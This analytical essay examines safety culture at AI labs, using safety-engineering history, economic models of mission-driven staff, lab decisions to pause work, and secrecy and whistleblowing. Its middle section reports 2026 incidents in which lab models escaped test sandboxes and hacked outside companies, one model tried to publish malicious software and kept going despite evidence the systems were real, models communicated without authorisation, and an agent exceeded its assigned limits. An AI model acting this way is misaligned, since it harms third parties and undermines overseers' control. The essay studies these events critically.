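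The Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's culture and organisation for the loss of the shuttle as much as the foam that struck its wing. It compared NASA with SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, and recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding and the sole power to waive technical requirements.

### Loyalty and concealment

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan compared the optimism of researchers like Rochlin and La Porte with Charles Perrow's theory that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and leave little time to intervene. He tested the two views on the American nuclear forces, which had money and discipline and were acutely aware of the stakes.

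He found a long series of near misses. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at what turned out to be a bear climbing the fence and set off a sabotage alarm. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the signal for pilots to take off in interceptors armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway with his lights flashing.

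An optimist can reply that the officer did stop them and that no nuclear weapon ever went off by accident. Sagan thought luck had played a large part, and the record isn't enough to settle that dispute. His point about loyalty does not depend on the answer. He argued that intense training, isolation and pride in the unit, which other researchers had credited with making organisations reliable, also gave people a motive to hide errors that would embarrass the unit. Commanders also can't learn why the system nearly failed if they insist that it worked.

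### Counting errors

Concealment makes accident statistics hard to interpret. Amy Edmondson, a researcher at Harvard, expected better-led nursing teams to make fewer mistakes with drugs. In *Learning from Mistakes is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared eight units in two hospitals and found more recorded errors in the better-led teams. An interviewer who did not know these results then found that nurses tended to talk openly about mistakes in the units with high error counts and often feared blame in those with low counts. Edmondson concluded that good leadership had probably led nurses to report more errors, not to make more. This inference is plausible but unproven, because the study covered only eight units and the true number of mistakes was unknown.

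Larger studies measure "safety climate", the priority that employees think their organisation gives to safety. A 2006 meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke found a correlation of −0.22 between safety climate and accidents. Accidents are fewer where the climate is better, but the correlation accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation. In another meta-analysis, in 2010, Jeremy Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted later climate better than climate predicted later injuries. Part of the correlation therefore seems to arise because accidents convince people that their employer is careless.

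These are mostly ordinary workplace injuries, and a workplace can have few of them and still be at risk of a disaster. Managers at BP's Texas City refinery had treated a falling injury rate as a sign that the plant was safe before an explosion there killed 15 people in 2005. So if a lab's staff all say that their employer takes safety seriously, that is some evidence that they will avoid routine mistakes but very little evidence that they will avoid a catastrophe.

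### When the labs' models reached outside systems

Between July and September 2026, all four labs disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Most of the known cases happened during tests of how well a model could hack.

OpenAI's incident came first. On 16 July Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had entered its systems. Five days later OpenAI acknowledged that its own models were responsible (Straight Arrow News, *Frontier AI models escaped testing safeguards as Trump weighs regulations*). OpenAI said a vulnerability in the test environment had let the models reach the internet. Hugging Face noticed the attack, but some OpenAI staff had seen a warning sign much earlier. In a letter to Amodei, congressman Greg Casar pointed out that, by OpenAI's own account, one of its teams had observed unauthorised communication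 among the models in late May and nobody had escalated it (Casar, 2026).

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own test records on 23 July, and by the next day it had found three break-ins. It published them on 30 July. The two victims it had reached by then had not noticed the break-ins. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the cause was a misunderstanding with Irregular, an outside firm that built the tests. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. In August, while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator, staff found a fourth break-in, from January, in records that the first search had missed.

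On 5 August Meta disclosed that its Muse model had hacked another company, and it too attributed this to a misconfiguration in a test by Irregular. On 18 September Google reported that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test in May. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google disclosed this after an inquiry from The Wall Street Journal. Google said the model had guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two.

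These are only the known cases. In July Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the research group Palisade, told Reuters he suspected that leading AI companies had missed or kept quiet about other incidents, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 companies during tests*. The Google disclosure supported his suspicion, as did an incident in which OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki and other sites. OpenAI chose not to disclose that incident until Reuters reported it in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

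### How the labs explained themselves

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each pointed first to a defect in the test environment. Google described how its model got in, but that does not explain why the model attacked companies unrelated to the test.

Anthropic went furthest in arguing that its models were not really at fault, and later went furthest in withdrawing that argument. In July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test setup was more to blame than the models' dispositions. It said its models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that everything they found was part of the exercise. It also listed differences between its incidents and OpenAI's, but conceded that one model's attempts to publish malicious software "fall short of ideal behavior". That model was Claude Mythos 5.

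By 31 August Anthropic blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In September it withdrew its July explanation that the models had mistaken the real internet for a simulation. Staff had believed this because the models had written it in their reasoning. When staff then re-ran Mythos 5 from points in the original record, with stronger signs that the systems were real, it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed, and explained that it had been in a hurry to disclose.

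The hurry is a fair excuse for the July post but a weaker one for a letter to Congress, where Anthropic described the incidents as "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, takes this line from a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, who adds that the company later walked it back. On Mowshowitz's reading, Amodei agreed in his reply to Calvin that Anthropic could have handled the letter better and took responsibility, but suggested that some errors are to be expected.

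There is also reason to doubt that misconfiguration was ever a sufficient explanation. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

Rep. Greg Casar called OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to Congress insufficient. He told OpenAI that its answer revealed "improper sandboxing and flawed cybersecurity practices", according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). (Sandboxing means sealing a program off from other systems.) He complained to Anthropic that it had not fully answered most of his questions, including whether anyone had noticed unusual activity before 23 July.

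### Conviction and operational care

The same kind of mistake affected both Anthropic and Meta in tests by the same contractor. Anthropic grew out of the AI safety community and Meta did not, so a sense of mission evidently did not prevent the mistake.

SUBSAFE's rule about evidence was made to prevent this kind of mistake. Claude was told that it had no internet access, but neither Anthropic nor Irregular had verified that claim. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense". Anthropic now asks outside testers to take precautions, most of them similar to SUBSAFE's: confirming before every test that the environment is sealed, having the model try to escape under close supervision, and monitoring each run as it happens.

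Anthropic had begun a company-wide security drive in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, so indifference does not explain the lapse. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in this work, especially those run by outsiders. Staff seem to have put their effort where they expected danger and to have seen a test full of fictional companies as harmless. Conscientious people can easily make this mistake, because testing is something careful labs do.

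Some of what happened resembles Vaughan's account of Challenger more closely. Anthropic had seen milder versions of the same two faults in earlier models and described them in the reports it publishes with each release. It had also built automated checks for flawed training tasks, which can teach a model to cheat. By the spring, staff were producing new tasks faster than they could vet them, and reviewers dismissed some warnings as false alarms. The company suspects these flaws contributed to the incidents, though it found no single root cause. NASA's engineers had calculated how much erosion an O-ring could survive, but Anthropic had nothing comparable for recklessness. It wrote that its testing before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

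The labs cannot be ranked by their number of incidents, for Edmondson's reason. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and later scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, and a company that searched less thoroughly would have found fewer incidents. Anthropic reported break-ins that the victims had not noticed, published one of the transcripts, and publicly corrected its own account. One would hope for this from people who put the mission first, and it compares well with Google's disclosure, which followed a newspaper's inquiry. But Anthropic began searching only after a rival's failure had become public. It was also preparing to sell shares, so it may have had an ordinary commercial reason not to conceal a break-in.

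A shared mission seems to have done more for the labs' candour than for their routine care, perhaps partly because of whom they hire. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and argued that labs should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports. Mowshowitz, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes him as saying that, as far as he knew, he never met a colleague in three and a half years who had experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called the core of this criticism "substantial and correct". Mowshowitz knows of no such hires at Anthropic or Google either. He rates Anthropic's safety culture above its rivals', but he has also met people there who expect to muddle through because they think they are better at operations than everyone else, whereas an aircraft carrier's crew do not assume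 this about themselves.

Experienced safety engineers could probably have prevented the open connection, but they would have had more trouble with the models' behaviour once it was open. Robinson considers alignment a scientific problem that more effort and better procedures will not solve by themselves, because nobody yet knows how to do it. An inspector can measure whether a weld will hold at a given depth, but Anthropic says that building tests to show how a model will behave in use is an open research problem. In its simulated repeat of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer models still took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time.

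## How a shared commitment makes restraint affordable

A lab that doesn't know how to make a model safe can still refuse to release it, or wait before training the next one. Both choices reduce revenue, and staff whose bonuses shrink may leave for other jobs. The argument that a shared mission makes labs safer assumes that people who share the mission will stay anyway. Economists have worked out when this holds for employees in general, and several decisions since 2022 give some idea of whether it holds for AI labs.

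### Why believers cost less to keep

*Competition and incentives with motivated agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models workers who care about their employer's mission as well as their pay. A worker chooses an effort *e*, which is also the probability that her project succeeds. She dislikes this effort as much as she would dislike losing *e*²/2 in pay. If the project succeeds, her employer gains *π* and pays her a bonus *b*. She also gets satisfaction worth *m*, which is larger the more closely her idea of the mission matches her employer's.

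1. She chooses the effort that maximises (*b* + *m*)*e* − *e*²/2, which is *e* = *b* + *m*. Satisfaction motivates her exactly as money does.
2. Her employer anticipates this and chooses the bonus that maximises (*π* − *b*)(*b* + *m*), which is *b* = (*π* − *m*)/2.
3. Her effort is then (*π* + *m*)/2, so a worker who cares more gets a smaller bonus and still works harder.

In an invented example, a project is worth 0.8 to an employer if it succeeds. A worker who doesn't care about the mission is offered a bonus of 0.4 for success and succeeds 40 per cent of the time. A worker who gets satisfaction worth 0.4 from the project's success is offered a bonus of only 0.2 but succeeds 60 per cent of the time. The employer's expected profit is 0.16 with the first worker and 0.36 with the second.

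This solution applies to workers who have no tempting offer from anyone else. Many AI researchers do have one, so a lab also has to satisfy a stay-or-leave condition. A researcher stays if

*w* + *m* ≥ *v* + *n*

where *w* is her yearly pay at the lab, *m* is now the yearly sum at which she values working for its mission, *v* is the pay she could get elsewhere, and *n* is the value she places on the other employer's mission.

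Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lab pays a researcher $700,000 and a software company whose purpose doesn't interest her offers $900,000. If she values the lab's mission at $300,000, she will stay as long as the lab pays her at least $600,000. If the lab then delays a product and her smaller bonus brings her pay down to $620,000, she will still stay. A colleague with the same pay and outside offer who values the mission at $220,000 needs at least $680,000, so the delay would cause him to leave.

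The advantage shrinks if the rival offer comes from another lab. If she values that lab's mission at $250,000, she needs $850,000 to stay and would leave even without a delay. Anthropic and OpenAI publish such similar missions that Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI must depend largely on whether researchers trust one company more than the other to act on its mission.

The value of *m* also depends on what the lab does. A delay may make a researcher prouder of her employer if she cares mainly about the goal, but it might make her wonder why she is there if she cares mainly about the strategy of staying at the frontier. Besley and Ghatak warn that matching workers to a mission can entrench resistance to innovation. A lab that hired people committed to staying at the frontier could meet that resistance if its leaders wanted to stop.

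Staff bear only part of the cost of restraint. Suppose a delay loses a lab $2 billion in revenue and each of its 5,000 employees accepts $80,000 less (these figures are invented). That covers $400 million, and investors have to absorb the other $1.6 billion. A shared commitment therefore removes the fear of losing staff as an obstacle to restraint, but investors' impatience remains one.

There is some testimony that restraint helps with recruitment. Amodei says that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because it was known for a responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but points out that candidates who need to show "cultural fit" have a reason to cite such a practice whether or not it mattered to them. Departures may be more informative. Jacob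 Coxon left because he thought Anthropic was holding back too little, and no source cited here names anyone who left for the opposite reason.

### The products and customers Anthropic gave up

Anthropic finished training its first Claude in the summer of 2022, when it had about 50 employees. According to TIME's *Inside Anthropic*, Amodei chose to do more internal safety testing instead of releasing it, because he did not want to set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later, and the race began anyway. TIME estimates that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars. Amodei told the magazine that he suspected the decision was right, "but it's not totally clear-cut".

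The claim that this decision cost billions is a judgement made in hindsight. Nobody knew that summer how popular a chatbot would be, so Amodei gave up a chance of success rather than a known fortune. A company of 50 people might also have struggled to serve millions of users. Still, conviction explains this case better than it explains most later ones, because no regulator or journalist was pressing Anthropic to hold back a product they had never heard of, and none of its models had yet caused a scandal.

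Anthropic's motive for restricting Mythos in 2026 is harder to judge. The company announced Mythos Preview, said it was too dangerous for general release, mainly because of its skill at hacking, and two months later sold the public a version called Fable. Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* expresses sympathy with cynics who call such warnings scare-mongering for the sake of marketing. Calling a model too powerful to sell does advertise it. But Anthropic also gave up two months of general sales of its best product, and Fable had safeguards that Mythos Preview lacked. The company may have been motivated by both safety and marketing, and it would have acted much the same for either reason.

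In February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until the end of the week to remove its restrictions on military use of Claude. Amodei refused to lift two of them, on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. Reason's *Anthropic CEO Refuses Pentagon Demands To Remove Safeguards on Military AI* (2026) reports that Hegseth threatened to cut ties, to invoke a law that lets the government direct industrial production, and to declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk". That designation would have banned other military suppliers from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon, so Anthropic stood to lose much more than its own defence contract, which The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei backs President Trump on AI policy* put at $200 million.

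Anthropic was willing to work for the military. *'We Cannot In Good Conscience Accede To Their Request'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the Pentagon already used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Amodei accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence. He objected that current models are too unreliable and offered to help make them more reliable, but the Pentagon declined.

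The stay-or-leave condition suggests another reason for the refusal. If enough of Anthropic's staff would have resigned over a surveillance contract, the company might have lost more by complying than the contract was worth. This is speculation, since nobody has published what the staff would have done. If it is right, the shared mission made restraint easier and also made giving in worse for the company than refusing.

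### Six weeks against a three-month lead

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends on the choices of the people who build it, including whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. On 30 November 2026 he announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wanted the time mainly to guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. ABC News reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that he said no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused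 the general release of new advanced models.

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If "a few months" means three, or 13 weeks, a lab with that lead loses 46 per cent of it by waiting six weeks while its rival carries on. Against Chinese labs, which he puts at most 6 to 12 months behind, it loses between 12 and 23 per cent.

The pace of research makes the delay a bigger setback than it looks. METR, which Anthropic had invited to review its internal data, estimated in November that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that speed, Anthropic loses as much progress in a six-week delay as it would have lost in 12 weeks in 2025.

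The pause may set Anthropic back less than the calculation suggests. The calculation assumes that the rival keeps training, but OpenAI had interrupted its own training that autumn. If OpenAI also lost six weeks, neither gained on the other. The delay also applies only to pretraining. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one person asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining one set of models and be spending the time and computing power on the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a sham, somebody inside would expose it. That is a fair point if the staff believe in the mission and are more loyal to it than to the company. Outsiders cannot tell from the announcement which commenter is right.

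Anthropic's shares rose by 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, from $91.88 to $106.45. The company had listed only 11 days before, so some staff and leaders may have expected investors to sell if it delayed, but an employee with 10,000 shares became $145,700 richer that Monday. The price may have risen for an unrelated reason. Investors may also have thought that a lab able to wait must be comfortably ahead, or that the delay made an accident or a harsh law less likely. Because the price rose, the delay did not test whether staff would accept less money. Anthropic may still have lost part of its lead, which a share price does not measure.

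Amodei also announced an experimental rule for Anthropic alone. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. For legislation that would bind everyone, Amodei suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic's voluntary wait is therefore about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one its chief executive thinks might be right if its rivals had to wait too. The difference roughly indicates how much competition still limits what a committed lab will do alone.

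### The promise to pause

Anthropic committed in 2023 to stop training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. This commitment was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties safeguards to a model's capabilities. On 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth issued his ultimatum, Anthropic published a third version of the policy without that commitment. According to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*, the company would no longer halt work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor had already released a similar one.

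Anthropic gave two reasons for dropping its promise to pause dangerous AI development. It said governments had come to care more about competitiveness than safety, so the regulation it had hoped for had not arrived. Its policy document also argued that if one lab stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would end up leading the field, and the lab that had stopped could no longer do useful safety research. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, said unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who described the change as a refusal to go on "tying [ourselves] to the mast".

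Holden Karnofsky advocated the change from inside the company but did not work there when it made the promise. He thinks specific commitments were a mistake from the start and published goals work better. The new version adds regular roadmaps and risk reports. Defenders of the new version can also argue that the old policy had already achieved much of its purpose, since OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted their own frameworks and legislators in California and New York had written the idea into law.

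Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts most of this record but still thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. He gives it credit for announcing the change in advance. But he argues that labs and governments will now find it harder to trust one another's commitments, and he reports that some observers no longer believe any lab's safety promises. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic had said from the beginning that it would have to revise the policy quickly.

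The spokesperson's answer is a better defense of changing details than of removing the central promise. Anthropic already had rivals in 2023, and a promise to pause is only useful when pausing would hurt the company. Under the new version, the company is freest to continue when its competitors are close, which is also when it will be most tempted to cut corners. But if pausing alone would make the world less safe, keeping the promise would have done harm for the sake of consistency. Which concern matters more depends on how much good a leading lab does by staying ahead, and nobody has measured that.

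None of the reasons Anthropic gave concerned its staff, such as a risk that researchers would leave if a pause cut their pay. Its leaders decided that a pause would not achieve its purpose. The company could afford a pause because its staff were devoted to the goal, but the leaders chose not to commit to one because they believed in their strategy. The change may even have led a committed employee to leave. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, had resigned earlier that year, reportedly in part because of changes to the company's safety policy.

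Anthropic still delayed its next model nine months after dropping the promise. But such delays are now at its leaders' discretion, so outsiders have to guess at their judgement to predict the next decision.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's

In October 2026 the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin asked what kind of company Anthropic really was and listed nine things it had done that seemed to contradict its talk of slowing down. Amodei answered with a list of measures from the past year that had lost the company money or political goodwill. Mowshowitz set out both lists, and the table arranges them by subject.

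| Subject | Calvin's complaints | Amodei's costly measures |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power and research speed | An in-house team to design chips; deals for $500 billion of computing power; heavy internal spending on faster AI research; Claude "leads" 26 per cent of AI development tasks | None |
| Products and customers | None | Strict filters on biology; the delay of Mythos; no sales to companies based in China; the clash with the Pentagon |
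| Laws | A draft federal bill that would override parts of state law | Support for California's safety law, SB 53; support for export controls; the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* |
| Own rules and reports | RSP version 3; a weaker "compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal use of models; a letter to Congress that blamed break-ins on misconfiguration | Long published reports on models and risks |
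| Other | The remark that "you can't do safety from second place" | A gift of 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund |

Some of Calvin's complaints are stronger than others. Amodei dismissed the four about computing power and research speed as ordinary business that predated his call to slow down. A company can't undo $500 billion of contracts in a month, but these complaints are still relevant because a lab that is spending heavily to speed up its research is not yet slowing down. Amodei defended RSP version 3 and the compliance framework as necessary for flexibility, and conceded that the company could have handled the letter, the remark and the bill better.

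The bill deserves a closer look, because a lab's private lobbying is a better guide to its priorities than its essays. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, concluded that the policy team had put the company's business interests and political risks ahead of safety. He also quotes Charlie Bullock, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than an existing proposal, the FRONTIER Act, in its powers to make rules and to shut down a model in an emergency. Bullock thought one could defend the weaker powers if one feared that a president might use them against a company he disliked. (That fear is easy to understand after Hegseth's threats.)

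Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company wanted to override state law only in exchange for a strong national standard, and promised to revise that part of its draft bill. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be mainly a floor and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Outside criticism seems to have changed the company's position, or at least made the company state it more clearly.

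Amodei's measures vary just as much. The refusal to sell to Chinese companies has a price attached, since he says that Anthropic decided to "forgo several hundred million dollars in revenue", according to TechRadar's *‘We cannot in good conscience accede to their request’*. But the policy also pleased Washington, and export controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. (Even half a billion dollars is only a thousandth of the computing deals on Calvin's list, though the deals buy something in return and a lost sale does not.)

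Anthropic's support for SB 53 is better evidence. It was the only major AI company to back the law openly, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused it of using regulation to crush start-ups. The accusation is weak because the law applies only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Still, Sacks's hostility shows that Anthropic's support for the law hurt it politically.

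The strict filters on biology probably turn away some legitimate researchers, and Amodei says the company introduced them in response to worrying results in its own trials. The gift of stock is expensive, but it does not make a model safer or slow its development. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares politicians' slowness to that of Tolkien's talking trees, and publishing that comparison must have required little sacrifice.

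There is no common unit for weighing Amodei's list against Calvin's, though Amodei claims that his far outweighs it. The table shows that Anthropic gave up products, customers and political favour, but no research speed. This is roughly what one would expect from staff who share both the goal and the strategy, since they can turn away a customer without falling behind. The delay of pretraining, a month after the exchange, was the first clear entry under research speed.

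Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic made real sacrifices, but that in several cases other considerations, some of them hidden from the public, compelled it to act. Amodei admitted that one could suggest an ulterior motive for each decision, as one could for almost any decision by a large company. Such explanations are less convincing when they require a different motive in each case, such as publicity for Mythos, protection from competitors for SB 53, and fear of resignations in the Pentagon case.

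### Whether incidents and pressure are enough

OpenAI held back too. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it had put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, Lotz reports, it delayed training its most powerful models again because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. Later that month The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within the limits of its assignments in internal tests.

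OpenAI's staff probably agree less about AI risk than Anthropic's do, since some of the people most worried about it left to found Anthropic. Yet OpenAI interrupted its training twice before Anthropic delayed its own, and it gave up a flagship product. So a lab can show restraint without a uniformly committed staff.

Outside pressure can explain much of this. According to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Senator Chris Van Hollen demanded on 12 September that OpenAI withdraw GPT-6 Astra, which it was already selling, if it could not guarantee safety. By late October, eight states suing OpenAI were asking a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, because few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions.

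The same pressure applied to Anthropic. Amodei said that no incident had caused the November delay, but it followed a summer in which his company disclosed four break-ins by its own models and an autumn in which members of Congress told him that his first proposals were too weak. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* mentions, but does not adopt, some readers' view that Amodei's September essay was "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO". That suspicion fits the delay less well, because the delay came after the listing, when Anthropic had already raised the money. No one can say how much of the delay Anthropic would have undertaken in a quieter year.

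A shared mission best explains restraint when outside pressure was absent or pushed against it. Nobody outside Anthropic was asking it to withhold Claude in 2022, and in February 2026 the government was demanding fewer limits. OpenAI's pauses in August and September each followed a failure. Its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is the exception, since it acted on internal tests before the model reached the public, though by then the company had been through two months of scandal. Incidents and pressure may therefore be enough to make a lab stop after a warning. But they can't prevent a first failure that is already a catastrophe, so a lab would need some other reason to hold back beforehand.

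## How shared conviction protects secrets and what secrecy hides

Holding back a dangerous model does little good if a thief takes it or a rival learns how to build one like it. A lab that wants to exercise restraint therefore has to keep secrets, and people who believe in its mission have a reason to help. But this secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the lab is exercising any restraint.

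### Guarding files and ideas

A model's weights are a very large file, which a company can protect with technical controls. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it required a second person to approve access to the weights and limited how quickly data could leave the systems that held them. If the weights take up a terabyte and the limit is one megabyte a second (both figures are invented), copying them takes more than 11 days, during which somebody should notice.

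Training methods are hard to guard because a way to train a model with half the computation may fit into a few sentences, and a researcher who changes jobs takes it with her. Labs therefore restrict who hears about such methods. Amodei said in 2023 that Anthropic shared its most valuable training methods only with the people who needed them. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI staff developing a model called o1 had to make sure that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in a shared office.

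Trust can replace some of the policing that secrecy requires. Someone who thinks a leaked method could bring a catastrophe closer has a better reason to keep quiet than a confidentiality clause gives her. If her manager knows this, he can tell her more, and she may spot a mistake that the people on the project have missed.

Trust protects secrets less well as a lab grows. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a one in a thousand chance of leaking it in a given year. If 50 people know it, the chance of a leak that year is about 5 per cent. If 5,000 know it, the chance is over 99 per cent, and getting it back to 5 per cent would require each of them to be a hundred times less likely to leak. Conviction may make people more discreet, but probably not by that much, so a lab with thousands of employees has to keep some secrets from most of them.

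Loyalty would not have prevented most of the leaks that outsiders know about. It might have stopped Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026 of stealing AI trade secrets while he was building up a company in China. But Meta's first Llama model got out in 2023 because Meta had sent the weights to outside researchers, and somebody posted them online within about a week. In March 2026 Anthropic left a draft announcement of Mythos where anyone could find it, and days later it accidentally published the source code of its programming tool. (These are only the leaks that somebody noticed. A competent spy would not appear on the list.)

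Anthropic's written rules also leave it relying largely on trust to prevent theft by some insiders. Shortly before it activated its stricter security standard in 2025, the company narrowed the standard to exclude theft by insiders who already had access to the systems that process model weights. This may have been a reasonable choice, because defending against such people is expensive and slows research.

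In some formal models of AI races, labs take more risks when they know how close their rivals are, which is another argument for secrecy.

### Loyalty in place of accountability

People who can keep their methods secret can also hide their failures. Early in 2023, a hacker broke into an internal forum where OpenAI's staff discussed their technology. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that executives had told employees at a meeting in April 2023 but had not told the public or the FBI. They reasoned that the hacker had taken no customer data and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. That reasoning may have been correct, but the whole company knew about the break-in for more than a year before anyone outside could judge it.

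OpenAI used financial pressure, not just loyalty, to keep former employees quiet. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed in Vox that the company asked people who left to sign an agreement never to criticise it. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, expecting to lose equity worth about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

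Altman answered within a day or so that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the provision should never have been in its documents. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take equity back. He may not have read them closely, as busy executives often don't. The following week OpenAI released most former employees from the non-disparagement terms and dropped the terms from its standard exit papers. It also promised not to cancel vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his.

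OpenAI never took anyone's equity, but this is weak evidence that the clause was harmless, because a company doesn't need to carry out a threat that works. That July, a group of whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, that OpenAI's agreements had also discouraged staff from talking to regulators. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to talk to them.

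Anthropic had also used similar terms. Oliver Habryka, who runs the internet forum LessWrong, wrote in the summer of 2024 that the company had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements that they could not disclose. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that some severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms and conceded that these terms conflicted with the company's mission. He said Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce old ones against anyone with safety concerns. He added that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could mention them. Neel Nanda, who had signed one, replied that his had very explicitly said he could not, though he allowed that McCandlish might not have known this.

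Anthropic's terms were milder than OpenAI's in one important respect. OpenAI threatened to take away pay that people had already earned, whereas Anthropic seems to have offered severance pay in exchange for silence, so anyone who refused lost only the severance. Both companies hid the terms, though, and McCandlish's date suggests that Anthropic began removing them about two weeks after OpenAI's became a scandal. Such terms are common in American business, and probably nobody at Anthropic set out to gag its critics. But employees who cared a great deal about AI risk had worked for three years at a company that paid people not to criticise it, and most of them may not have known.

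### The right to warn

On 4 June 2024, 13 people published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two had worked at Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that AI companies know far more than the public about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work, and have only weak obligations to share this information. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much, because they mostly protect people who report crimes, and much of what worried the signatories was legal.

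They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. It will set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, with regulators and with an independent organisation.
3. It will let current and former employees raise such concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
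4. It will not retaliate against people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets an employee decide when the other channels have failed. A believer in secrecy can reasonably object that one mistaken whistleblower could publish something that helps a thief or a terrorist.

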